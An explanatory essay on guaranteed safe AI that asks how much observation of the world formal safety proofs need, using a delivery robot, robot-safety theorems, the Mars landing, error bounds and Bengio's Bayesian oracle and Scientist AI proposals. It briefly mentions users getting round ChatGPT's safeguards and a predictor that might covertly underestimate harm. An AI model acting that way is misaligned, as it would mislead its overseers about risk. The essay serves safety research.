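# How much world monitoring would verified-safe AI require in open environments?

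## What is a safety guarantee relative to a world model?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. It grew out of formal verification, in which engineers specify exactly what a program or chip must do and then prove, usually with a computer's help, that the design does it in every case. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have a more ambitious goal, which is to prove what effects a powerful AI system will have on the world once deployed.

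A proof that an AI system is safe has to start from a description of the world. Building that description, filling it with facts and noticing when the facts change all require observation. How much observation is needed, and of whom, is still in dispute. The answer matters most where the system works among people who have no connection with its operator.

### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, sets out the definition. The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency pursues the same idea. The paper starts with the limits of testing. Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, but testers can miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also depend on assumptions about the world.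 If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only for as long as other drivers behave as they did during the test. They may well start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

The proposed alternative has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment, used to predict what would happen if the system gave a certain output. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

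The definition adds a condition on each part. The specification should encode the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof certificate or a probability bound. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of including too many possible effects.

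An appendix puts this into symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The AI system is a policy π, which takes everything observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. Given a state and an action, m returns a set of distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. It returns a set because some things have no probability that anybody can defend. Nobody can give the odds that a particular pedestrian will turn left, so the model may include every path the pedestrian could take, and the verifier then has to check them all. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.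 The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

The real world does not appear in these formulas. The verifier works on π and m, and only the requirement that the model cover all relevant effects ties m to reality. How demanding that requirement is depends on which effects count as relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. A specification about collisions needs a model of moving bodies. They concede that a specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed model, because whether advice does harm can depend on all sorts of facts about the person who follows it.

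### Why a claim about outcomes needs a model

The manufacturer of a robot that delivers groceries along pavements might want to prove that the robot's software never commands a speed above 1.5 metres per second, whatever the sensors report. This claim is about the software's inputs and outputs, so an engineer can prove it from the code alone by reasoning over every possible sensor reading, and it stays true on any street.

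The customers and the neighbours care more about whether the robot will run into somebody. That depends on the code, but also on how well the wheels grip wet paving and how fast people move, so analysing the program alone can't settle it. A proof about outcomes also needs premises about the street, and the world model contains those premises.

Proofs of this sort exist. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, modelled a robot with a maximum acceleration A, a braking power b and a reaction time of at most ε. Everyone else in the model may move in any way at all, provided that nobody exceeds a top speed V. They then proved with a theorem prover that the robot stays safe, in a sense explained below, if at speed v it accelerates only when its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

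v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far somebody else can come towards it while it brakes. The rest covers the reaction time, during which the robot may still be speeding up and the other party may still be approaching. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. If nobody nearby moves faster than 2 m/s, a brisk walk, the robot needs a gap of about 2.6 metres. If a cyclist may come past at 7 m/s, it needs about 7.1 metres, so on a busy pavement it will be stopped much of the time.

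The resulting guarantee is called passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot was stationary at the time. This is weaker than it sounds, because the robot may still stop suddenly in a cyclist's path. Mitsch and colleagues proved several versions of the guarantee, and the one that protects other road users more strongly requires more facts about those users.

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What the model assumes about others |
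|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Nothing else moves |
| Passive safety | It is at a standstill in any collision | A top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | A top speed, a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety, except towards obstacles from outside its field of view, and it can always stop within the area it sees | A top speed |

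The theorems hold for every value of V because V is only a symbol in them. A guarantee for a particular street requires a number for V, which the proof cannot provide. Mitsch and colleagues state that verification can show that a model contains no errors of the kind in question, but not that the model is realistic.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

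- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code, as they do in an ordinary chatbot that its developer has only tested.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the model. For the delivery robot this could be a neural network that has learned from street video to predict the next few seconds, by a route nobody can read.
- Level 2: a machine-learning system generates causal models, and its developers test whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made, such as those in the scientific literature. Bengio has proposed a system of this type, in which a neural network samples theories according to how probable the data make them.
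- Level 3: human experts fully audit the causal models, even if a machine wrote them. A language model might write a simulation of a street crossing as a readable program, which traffic engineers then check.
- Level 4: a proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. Two of the authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, have suggested building such models in modules, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.
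- Level 5: there is again no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world. The robot's speed limit, as a claim about what the software commands, is an example.

The scale is a little loose. The paper puts engineers' handwritten models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars at Level 4 or 5, but the definitions seem to place them nearer Level 3, since nobody derives a tyre's grip from particle physics. Level 5 is also not a good general goal, because hardly any interesting statement about pedestrians is true in all possible worlds. According to the paper, real systems will probably mix levels, with rigorous models of the engineered parts and weaker ones of the people around them.

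Models higher on the scale still need data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous to humans, because that depends on what human cells happen to be like, which has to be learned from data and observation. How complete the data must be is one of the main points of contention. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to sceptics by one of the paper's co-authors, accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model matches the world perfectly, but denies that the model therefore needs complete measurements. The model can instead be a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50 can be right without an exact reading, although someone still needs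 grounds for believing that the temperature will stay within that limit.

### What engineers proved about the Perseverance landing

Formal verification gave some help in landing the rover Perseverance on Mars in 2021. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic who uses this case to show that verifying software is far from verifying an outcome, because the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the physical process of landing. The critic is right about this difference but overstates what was proved.

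Much of the crater was dangerous, with cliffs, rocks and dune fields from which a rover could not escape. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team identified these hazards from orbital images before launch. During the descent, a camera photographed the ground, a computer matched landmarks against the stored map, and the lander steered for the safest spot within reach. According to slides from JPL (2021), the NASA laboratory that built the rover, that computer contained a general-purpose processor with its flight software, a power card, and a vision card with two FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

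The proof covered the logic on the FPGA. Hupcey and Campbell report in *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* that engineers used PropCheck on the chip design, alongside their simulations. Property checking searches every state that a design can reach, so it can rule out a design error for every legal input. The engineers used two companion tools to find places where signals pass between parts of the chip that run on different clocks or resets, because a signal caught at the wrong moment can settle on an unpredictable value. Campbell works for Siemens EDA, which sells these tools, and the article's title claims much more than its contents support. The proof did not cover the separate processor, which, according to the article, rejected false landmark matches and estimated the lander's position. It also did not cover the accuracy of the map or the behaviour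 of the rockets.

Confidence in the landing itself came from testing. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) describes laboratory tests of the hardware under vacuum, vibration and extreme temperatures, then simulations of dark, windy and overly sunny days, then flights. The team flew the system on a helicopter, on a rocket over the Mojave Desert in 2014 and on another helicopter in Death Valley in 2019. One engineer said that the rocket flights "laid pretty much all remaining doubts to rest". The rover landed 5 metres from its target, and the requirement was to land within 60.

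So even here, the outcome depended on surveying the landing site from orbit and photographing it again on the way down. Mars is also easy to model in one respect, because its cliffs don't move and there would be no people at the site.

### Closed and open environments

A chess program works in a closed environment. The rules determine every move either player can make, and they don't change during the game, so they are a complete and short world model. They are also much simpler than any program that plays well, which gives Dalrymple and colleagues some reason to hope that a model of the world may likewise be easier to understand than the AI that acts in it. But people could write down all of chess because they invented it, which isn't true of an open environment such as a pavement.

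An open environment is one whose participants, conditions and possible events nobody can list in advance and the operator cannot control. In such an environment, the delivery robot will meet toddlers, dogs on long leads, roadworks and snow, and eventually customers of a scooter-hire scheme that did not exist when its engineers finished their model. Openness comes in degrees, and an operator can reduce it, for example by keeping the same robot in a warehouse closed to visitors, where it has far fewer situations to handle.

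Engineers of automated driving call this problem "open context". *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade et al., 2019) describes a setting with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, which no formal description can fully capture and which keeps changing after the product's release. The paper distinguishes verification from validation. Verification compares a system with a description that can, at least in principle, be written out in full. Validation checks whether that description fits the purpose and surroundings people actually have in mind. If an all-knowing observer could classify every combination of purpose, surroundings and system as valid or invalid, validation would become verification. Without such an observer, a system can match its specification exactly and still fail on the road because an assumption behind the specification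 was wrong or is no longer true.

Poddey and colleagues conclude that no complex system in an open context will ever be free of all risk, so the aim has to be the absence of unreasonable risk. They also conclude that validation has to continue for as long as the system is in use. They point out that what a model must contain depends on the machine. Nearby metal structures may matter to a robot that steers by radar, while heat is mostly irrelevant to a robot without a thermal sensor.

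### Four kinds of world monitoring

World monitoring means collecting any data about the world outside the AI system that a safety guarantee depends on. It covers four activities, which differ in when they happen and who is observed.

One is gathering data to build the model. Before the delivery robot makes its first trip, its operator needs to know how fast people, bicycles and scooters travel on those pavements in order to set a value for V. The operator also needs a map of kerbs and crossings, and braking tests on wet and icy ground. Some of this data can come from a test track. Much of the rest can come from samples, and the operator can delete the raw footage once the engineers have their numbers.

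The robot also has to measure the current state of its surroundings. In the model of Mitsch and colleagues, it needs new readings of its own speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle in every control cycle to decide whether to accelerate. If the robot's position is measured only to within half a metre, the required gap grows by half a metre. For this purpose, the robot does not need to identify who the obstacle is or keep the reading after acting on it. But the sensor may take in far more than distance, particularly if it is a camera.

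Checking that the model still holds is a separate task from driving. If the proof assumed a top speed of 7 m/s and a scooter goes by at 9 m/s, one of the guarantee's premises is false, even if nothing bad happened. A runtime monitor can check for such violations and hand control to a simpler, trusted fallback. These checks can require more information than driving does. The formula for the safe gap uses the distance to other people and the assumed limit V, but not anyone's actual speed. To find out whether someone has exceeded the limit, the robot has to track individuals from one moment to the next.

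The last activity is inspection, to establish that the deployed system is the one that somebody verified. The proof covers a design, but the robot on the pavement has worn brake pads, last week's software update and perhaps a cheaper replacement sensor. If its brakes no longer deliver the b in the formula, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention formally verified systems that hackers compromised by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware, and they discuss components that would reveal tampering. Inspection examines the operator's own property and largely leaves passers-by alone, but it requires access, and a city council or an injured pedestrian with reason to doubt the operator will want someone else to carry it out.

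## How accurate must the world model be?

The proof about the delivery robot is only as reliable as the model it starts from. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to work out how reliable that has to be. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that a policy is safe in the model for n steps. Then the policy should be safe in the real world for those n steps with probability at least

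(1 − ε)^n

Small errors add up quickly in this formula. A robot that reads its sensors and chooses an action ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If its model is wrong once in a million steps, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 96.5% for an hour and about 42% for a full day. An operator who wants 99% for a year, or about 315 million steps, needs an ε near 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is one error in 31 billion steps.

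### How long it takes to show that a model is right

Someone has to estimate ε, and the most direct way is to compare the model with the world for a long time and count the errors. If there are none, the rule of three applies: after N independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This works because at a failure rate of 3/N, all N trials would succeed only about 5% of the time. To bring 3/N down to 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹, the operator needs about 94 billion steps without an error, which is 300 years of operation by one robot. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 years.

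The rate of ten steps a second cancels out, so it doesn't affect the result. A 99% guarantee for any period needs an error-free record about 300 times as long as the period, and a 99.99% guarantee needs one about 30,000 times as long. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind the British programme, gives a sample specification about as strict as the second. It requires the AI controller to keep the probability of harm to anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing below 10⁻⁴. If that limit applied to a year's work, and the chance of a model error had to stay within it, the record would need to cover about 30,000 machine-years.

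These figures assume that errors are independent and that their rate stays constant. Independence matters little for the formula. However the errors are correlated, the chance of completing n steps without one is at least 1 − nε, which for the robot's hour is 96.4% instead of 96.5%. Independence matters far more for the record, since ten readings of the same empty pavement within one second are closer to one observation than to ten. The constant rate is harder to defend, because no street stays the same for even three years, let alone 300.

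A fleet of three thousand robots can collect 300 machine-years of data in about five weeks, but all of it comes from a single season, and if the robots share a map, an error in it can affect them all. A fleet also has more chances of a failure. If the operator wants 99% confidence that the model won't fail for any of the robots in the coming year, the whole fleet must run for 300 years without a failure, however many robots it has.

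The calculation is too strict in one way, because most model errors cause no accident. But a step counts as error-free only if somebody checked the model's premises at that step, which for this robot means measuring the speed of everyone nearby. The robots have to take these measurements even if the operator then deletes them and keeps only the count.

### Models that are slightly wrong all the time

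The footnote treats a model as either right or wrong at each step, but many models are slightly wrong all the time. For example, a model might put the chance that a pedestrian steps out at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 500. A standard result in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, is the simulation lemma, which gives an upper limit on how far such errors can distort a prediction of how well a policy will do.

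The lemma compares two versions of the world that have the same states and actions. A policy's value V is the sum of the rewards it can expect, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. Let ε_R be the most by which the two versions can differ about a reward. Let ε_T be the most by which they can differ about the next state, adding up the differences in probability over all states. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original result as

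|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead still count. It is squared in the second term, so the effect of errors about what happens next grows with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr found that this bound is far too loose over long horizons. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, and after enough steps those shares add up to more than the total. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the probability that both versions still assign in the same way. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains. That is the footnote's formula with ε_T/2 in place of ε, so much the same arithmetic applies to a model that is always a little wrong. Their improved bound is

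|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No better bound is possible in general, because the paper gives a two-state example that reaches it. In a version for the delivery robot, the model predicts that the robot never hits anyone, but the real robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone at each step and never works again after a collision. Each safe step earns a reward of 1. If 1 − γ is the chance that the trip ends at any given step, the value is the expected number of safe steps in a trip.

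| Effective horizon (steps) | Safe steps the model predicts | Safe steps in reality | Model's error | Limit from the original lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 | 99,990 |

From the first row to the second, a horizon ten times as long makes the error a hundred times as large. By the last row, the model's prediction is almost entirely wrong, and the original limit is useless because it is ten times the largest possible error.

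*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this compounding as the reason some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better analysis won't remove the problem, so any improvement has to come from how the model learns. The survey also describes a version of the lemma with an extra term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. An operator who gathers data with a slow, cautious robot therefore learns less about what a faster one will encounter.

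The lemma describes the worst case, and many errors disappear over time. If the model places the robot ten centimetres from its true position, the next sensor reading corrects the estimate, but nothing later undoes a collision.

One response, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Shortening the period makes each guarantee stronger. Over a year, though, the errors multiply just as before unless each renewal uses new measurements, and some measurements go out of date much faster than others.

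### Sound overapproximation and its price

A model that allows everything that can really happen has an ε of zero, so nobody has to estimate an error rate for it. This is the attraction of a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea formally by comparing two routes from the present to a description of the future. Let f be the way the real world moves from one state to the next, g the way the model does, and a the relation that links each real state to the model states that describe it. The condition is

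f # a ⪯ a # g

where # means "followed by". On the left, the world takes a step and somebody then describes the result. On the right, somebody describes the world first and the model takes the step. The model is sound if every result on the left also appears among the results on the right. The right-hand side may contain any number of extra results, and these are where the price comes in.

The table uses the safe-distance formula to show how large the robot's safe distance can get. The robot travels at 1.5 m/s, as in the earlier example, and only the model's top speed for everyone else changes.

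| Assumed top speed | Clear distance the robot needs | What would make the model false | Where the robot can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 3.5 m | Somebody running for a bus | Most pavements |
| 9 m/s | 8.9 m | A fast electric scooter | Quiet pavements |
| 30 m/s | 27.8 m | Almost nothing in a city | Empty streets |

The narrowest model needs the most monitoring, because people break its assumption every day and the robot has to detect it each time. For the middle one, the operator needs a survey of local traffic and a reason to think that it is still accurate. The widest needs hardly any data from the pavement, but it makes the robot nearly useless, since even at 0.5 m/s the robot would need 12 metres of clear space. If the model set no speed limit at all, the required distance would be infinite and the robot would be provably safe only when parked. That guarantee would be vacuous,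 because it would hold only by preventing the robot from doing its job.

Critics doubt that there is usually anything useful between a false model and a vacuous one. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, someone who appears to be the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". That goes too far for collisions, because the middle row is a usable model of a real pavement, although it supports only the promise that the robot will be stationary in any collision. The objection is much stronger where no known quantity, such as top speed, limits the harm.

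Human behaviour is the main difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose nondeterministic models instead, which give each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, as with the pedestrian who may or may not turn left. This works well for walking, because physics limits where a person can be a second from now, but much less well for persuasion. When one commenter asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, another proposed assuming that no message shorter than N bits can do psychological harm, and limiting the AI's messages accordingly. A safe value of N might be too low for the AI to say anything useful, and the proposer admitted that nobody knows a good value.

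For each state and action, a robust Markov model gives a range of transition probabilities, rather than single values or none at all, and the verifier assumes the worst value in the range. Suppose the operator has watched 30,000 steps at a crossing and nobody has run out. By the rule of three, the chance that somebody runs out is at most 1 in 10,000 per step, so the verifier has to allow for a 9.5% chance over 1,000 steps. After three million uneventful steps, that figure falls to 0.1%. The operator can therefore narrow the range by collecting more data, and can calculate how much is needed.

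### Does a guarantee need a complete measurement of the starting state?

To make predictions, a world model also needs data on the world's initial state. Andrew Dickson, the critic who raised the Mars landing, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the world require this data to be detailed and complete. He doesn't expect such data to be available in the near term for most serious threats from AI, and gives the human brain as an example. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The work took years, produced 1.4 petabytes of data and still needed people to correct the map by hand. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 zettabytes and would cover only one person's brain at one moment.

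In her reply to critics, Nora Ammann says that only a deterministic model needs complete data, and that otherwise bounds are often enough. Dalrymple's thesis uses the same idea. Its guarantee must hold for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, so the operator only has to show that the real one belongs to the family. Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that beats most people. Its engineers trained it in simulation and represented the contact between ball and soft rubber with three extra springs, without modelling the rubber in detail. But as Ammann acknowledges, the springs have no certified limit on their error, so they are evidence that simple models can be good enough to play well, which is less than a guarantee requires.

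Who is right depends on how fast uncertainty grows. Suppose the delivery robot knows a pedestrian's position to within 10 centimetres and assumes a top speed of 9 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the pedestrian could be anywhere within a metre of that position, and by then the robot has a new reading. A scan of the pedestrian's brain would add nothing to the proof, which already covers whatever the pedestrian decides to do.

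In a chaotic system, by contrast, small differences grow exponentially. If the error doubles every second, a measurement accurate to a millimetre will be off by a metre after about ten seconds. Measuring a thousand times more finely extends that to about twenty seconds. Bounds don't help much, because they soon become so wide that the guarantee is useless. Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains that are well understood and not dominated by chaos, and that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

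So the brain map is irrelevant to a specification about collisions, but much more relevant to one about disease or misinformation, where the harm depends on what happens inside bodies and minds. Even for collisions, the evidence for a bound has to cover extremes, which take a long time to sample because they are rare. To show by observation alone that fewer than one passer-by in a million exceeds 9 m/s, the operator would have to measure three million people and find no exception.

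The bound is sometimes easier to get by changing the environment than by measuring it. If a city requires speed limiters on hire scooters, for example, the operator can inspect scooters instead of timing riders. Omohundro, in a comment on Dickson's article, argues more generally that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about systems that already exist. That is good advice for scooters and computer chips, but engineers can't apply it to pedestrians.

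Omohundro also argues that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineering models are firmly based on it. Commenters disagreed about how much this helps. One said that each simplification, from quantum theory up to fluids and solids, loses accuracy in a way that physicists understand and can check. Another replied that the simplifications are local and specific to each application, and that engineers mostly rely on measurements at the higher level and then overbuild to cover effects they can't model. Engineers could calculate much of a model's error if the first commenter is right, but would have to measure it if the second is. The common practice of adding large safety margins suggests that they often have to measure it.

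### Has the problem only moved into the model?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to guaranteed safe AI as a whole. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification as one tool among several. One objection is that modern neural networks have far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't try to verify the weights. Instead, a separate gatekeeper checks each proposed action, whatever network produced it.

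The complaint about world models is harder to answer. A developer who proves a system safe relative to a model must still convince everyone that the model matches reality, so the difficulty remains and, in Hatfield-Dodds's words, "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds recommends putting the effort into threat modelling, in which developers list what could go wrong and explain why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

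Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the real world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is useful in practice, because once an assumption such as "nobody exceeds 9 m/s" is written down, a regulator can dispute it and a sensor can check it. But the fact that other methods have the same weakness doesn't show that anyone can establish the premises to the standard a guarantee needs, and listing threats doesn't establish a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

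They also have a more ambitious reply. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This seems to prove less than they want, because an AI can succeed by correcting its course as it goes, without an accurate long-range forecast. It also needs only one plan that works, while the guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong.

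### Many theories instead of one model

If no single model can be fully trusted, a system could use many and act cautiously where they disagree. ARIA, the agency that funds Safeguarded AI, has since widened the programme beyond sound bounds to include some estimates guaranteed to become correct only in the limit. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, has developed this kind of approach furthest.

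*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that considers several theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. The system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the data well become more probable. To judge an action, it multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that the theory predicts. It then takes the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as its estimate of the risk. The following example uses invented numbers for a robot about to cross a cycle path.

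| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of a collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists slow down here | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| They slow down only in daylight | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| They can't see the robot in time | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |

The average risk across all three theories is about 1.1%, which might be acceptable. The cautious rule picks the last theory, which puts the risk at 60%, so the robot waits. If further observation reduces that theory's probability to 0.001, the rule picks the daylight theory instead, and the estimate falls to 5%.

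Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data from an unchanging source, the estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also requires the true theory to be among the candidate theories from the start, with a probability above zero, which is a demanding condition on an open street. They extend the approach to data that aren't independent, and they stress that their bounds hold only with some probability.

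This method also needs many observations. Suppose that fast riders never come round a certain blind corner, and a rival theory predicts one in every million observations. Each uneventful observation counts very slightly against the rival theory, and it takes about three million to cut its odds by a factor of 20, in line with the rule of three. The Bayesian system's advantage is that it stays cautious until the data have made the rival theory implausible.

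A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different danger, that the system making the predictions might itself be untrustworthy. It proposes a design called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that estimates how probable statements about the world are, given a fixed body of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much more harm the answer might cause than giving no answer, and withholds it if the difference is too large.

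The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the most by which training could multiply that share. The theorem proves the inequality under stated conditions. The paper argues that both factors are small but does not measure them. According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns should be rare before training and that nothing in the training favours them. The paper also lists requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts, but does not give a finished algorithm.

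The theorem defines safety relative to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data. That conclusion may differ from the truth, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate world model. Honest mistakes caused by too little data are explicitly out of scope, as is the question of whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the best conclusion from its data, but a predictor that has never had data on electric scooters can be perfectly honest and still wrong about them. The training data are also fixed for each run, so if something new appears on the streets after training, somebody has to collect observations of it and include them in a larger dataset for a later run.

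## How much must be sensed to keep the model current?

A world model's record of the current state goes stale because people and vehicles keep moving after the last sensor reading. Its rules can also stop being true, for example when a scooter-hire scheme opens and traffic on the pavement gets faster. The delivery robot can correct a stale position with one new reading, but establishing a changed rule takes many observations, and then somebody has to repeat the proof.

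### How quickly a measurement goes stale

Suppose the robot knows exactly where a pedestrian is, and the model allows people to run at up to 5 m/s in any direction. After 0.2 seconds, the pedestrian must be within 1 metre of the measured position, but after 10 seconds they could be anywhere within 50 metres. The area the robot has to treat as occupied grows with the square of the time, so it would be 2,500 times as large. On most streets it would cover the whole pavement, and the robot would have to stop.

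For comparison, the table's last column shows the earlier example of a chaotic process, in which a 1-millimetre error doubles every second.

| Time since the last reading | How far the pedestrian may have moved | Area to treat as occupied | Error in the chaotic process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1 m | 3 m² | 1.1 mm |
| 1 s | 5 m | 79 m² | 2 mm |
| 10 s | 50 m | 7,900 m² | 1 m |
| 20 s | 100 m | 31,000 m² | 1 km |

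Pedestrians and chaotic processes call for different kinds of sensing. A robot tracking a pedestrian has to look often, because precision hardly matters. Measuring the pedestrian's position to within a millimetre instead of 10 centimetres keeps the reading useful for only 0.02 seconds longer. In the chaotic process, each tenfold gain in precision keeps a reading useful for only another 3.3 seconds.

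### The least information a controller needs

A result in control theory, the data-rate theorem, gives the smallest flow of information that can keep an unstable system steady. In the standard set-up, a sensor measures the system at each step and sends a message of limited length to a controller, which then makes a correction. For a linear system, where a fixed matrix turns each state into the next one before the correction, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the condition as

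R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over every i with |λᵢ| > 1

R is the number of bits the controller receives per step, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which an uncorrected deviation in a particular direction grows in one step. Deviations with a factor below 1 die out by themselves and need no data. A system with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 therefore needs more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 ≈ 1.6 bits per step.

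The case in which errors double shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the delivery robot balances on two wheels, and its tilt doubles at each step unless the motors correct it. The controller knows the tilt to within an interval 1 degree wide. One step later, the interval is 2 degrees wide. The motors can shift the whole interval towards upright, but only new data can narrow it. One bit tells the controller which half of the interval the tilt is in, which brings the width back to 1 degree. At one bit per step, the uncertainty therefore stays the same from step to step. At a lower rate it grows without limit, and at two bits per step it halves every step.

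The minimum is a rate per unit of time. If the tilt doubles every second, the controller needs more than one bit per second on average, whether the sensor reports ten times a second or once every ten seconds. After ten seconds without a report, the interval of possible tilts is 1,024 times as wide, so the next message must carry more than ten bits. But by then the robot would have fallen over. The size of the safe region therefore limits how long the controller can wait between reports, even if the average data rate is high enough.

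Random disturbances don't change this minimum, according to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), but only because the definition of stability is weak. It requires only that the average squared deviation stay finite, however large it gets. Keeping the deviation below a chosen limit, as safety specifications nearly always require, takes more data, and the amount depends on the disturbances.

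### Staying inside a safe set

Many safety specifications require a system to stay within some region and don't care where in the region it is. The matching quantity for this task is invariance entropy. Let r(T) be the smallest number of control plans, each fixed in advance, such that for every starting state in the region at least one plan keeps the system inside for T steps. The invariance entropy is the long-run growth rate of that number:

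h = lim (1/T) log₂ r(T), as T goes to infinity

A controller that has received k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ situations, so it can choose among at most 2ᵏ plans. The number of plans it needs sets the minimum number of bits it must receive. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) therefore interprets h as the smallest data rate above which a controller can keep the system inside the region.

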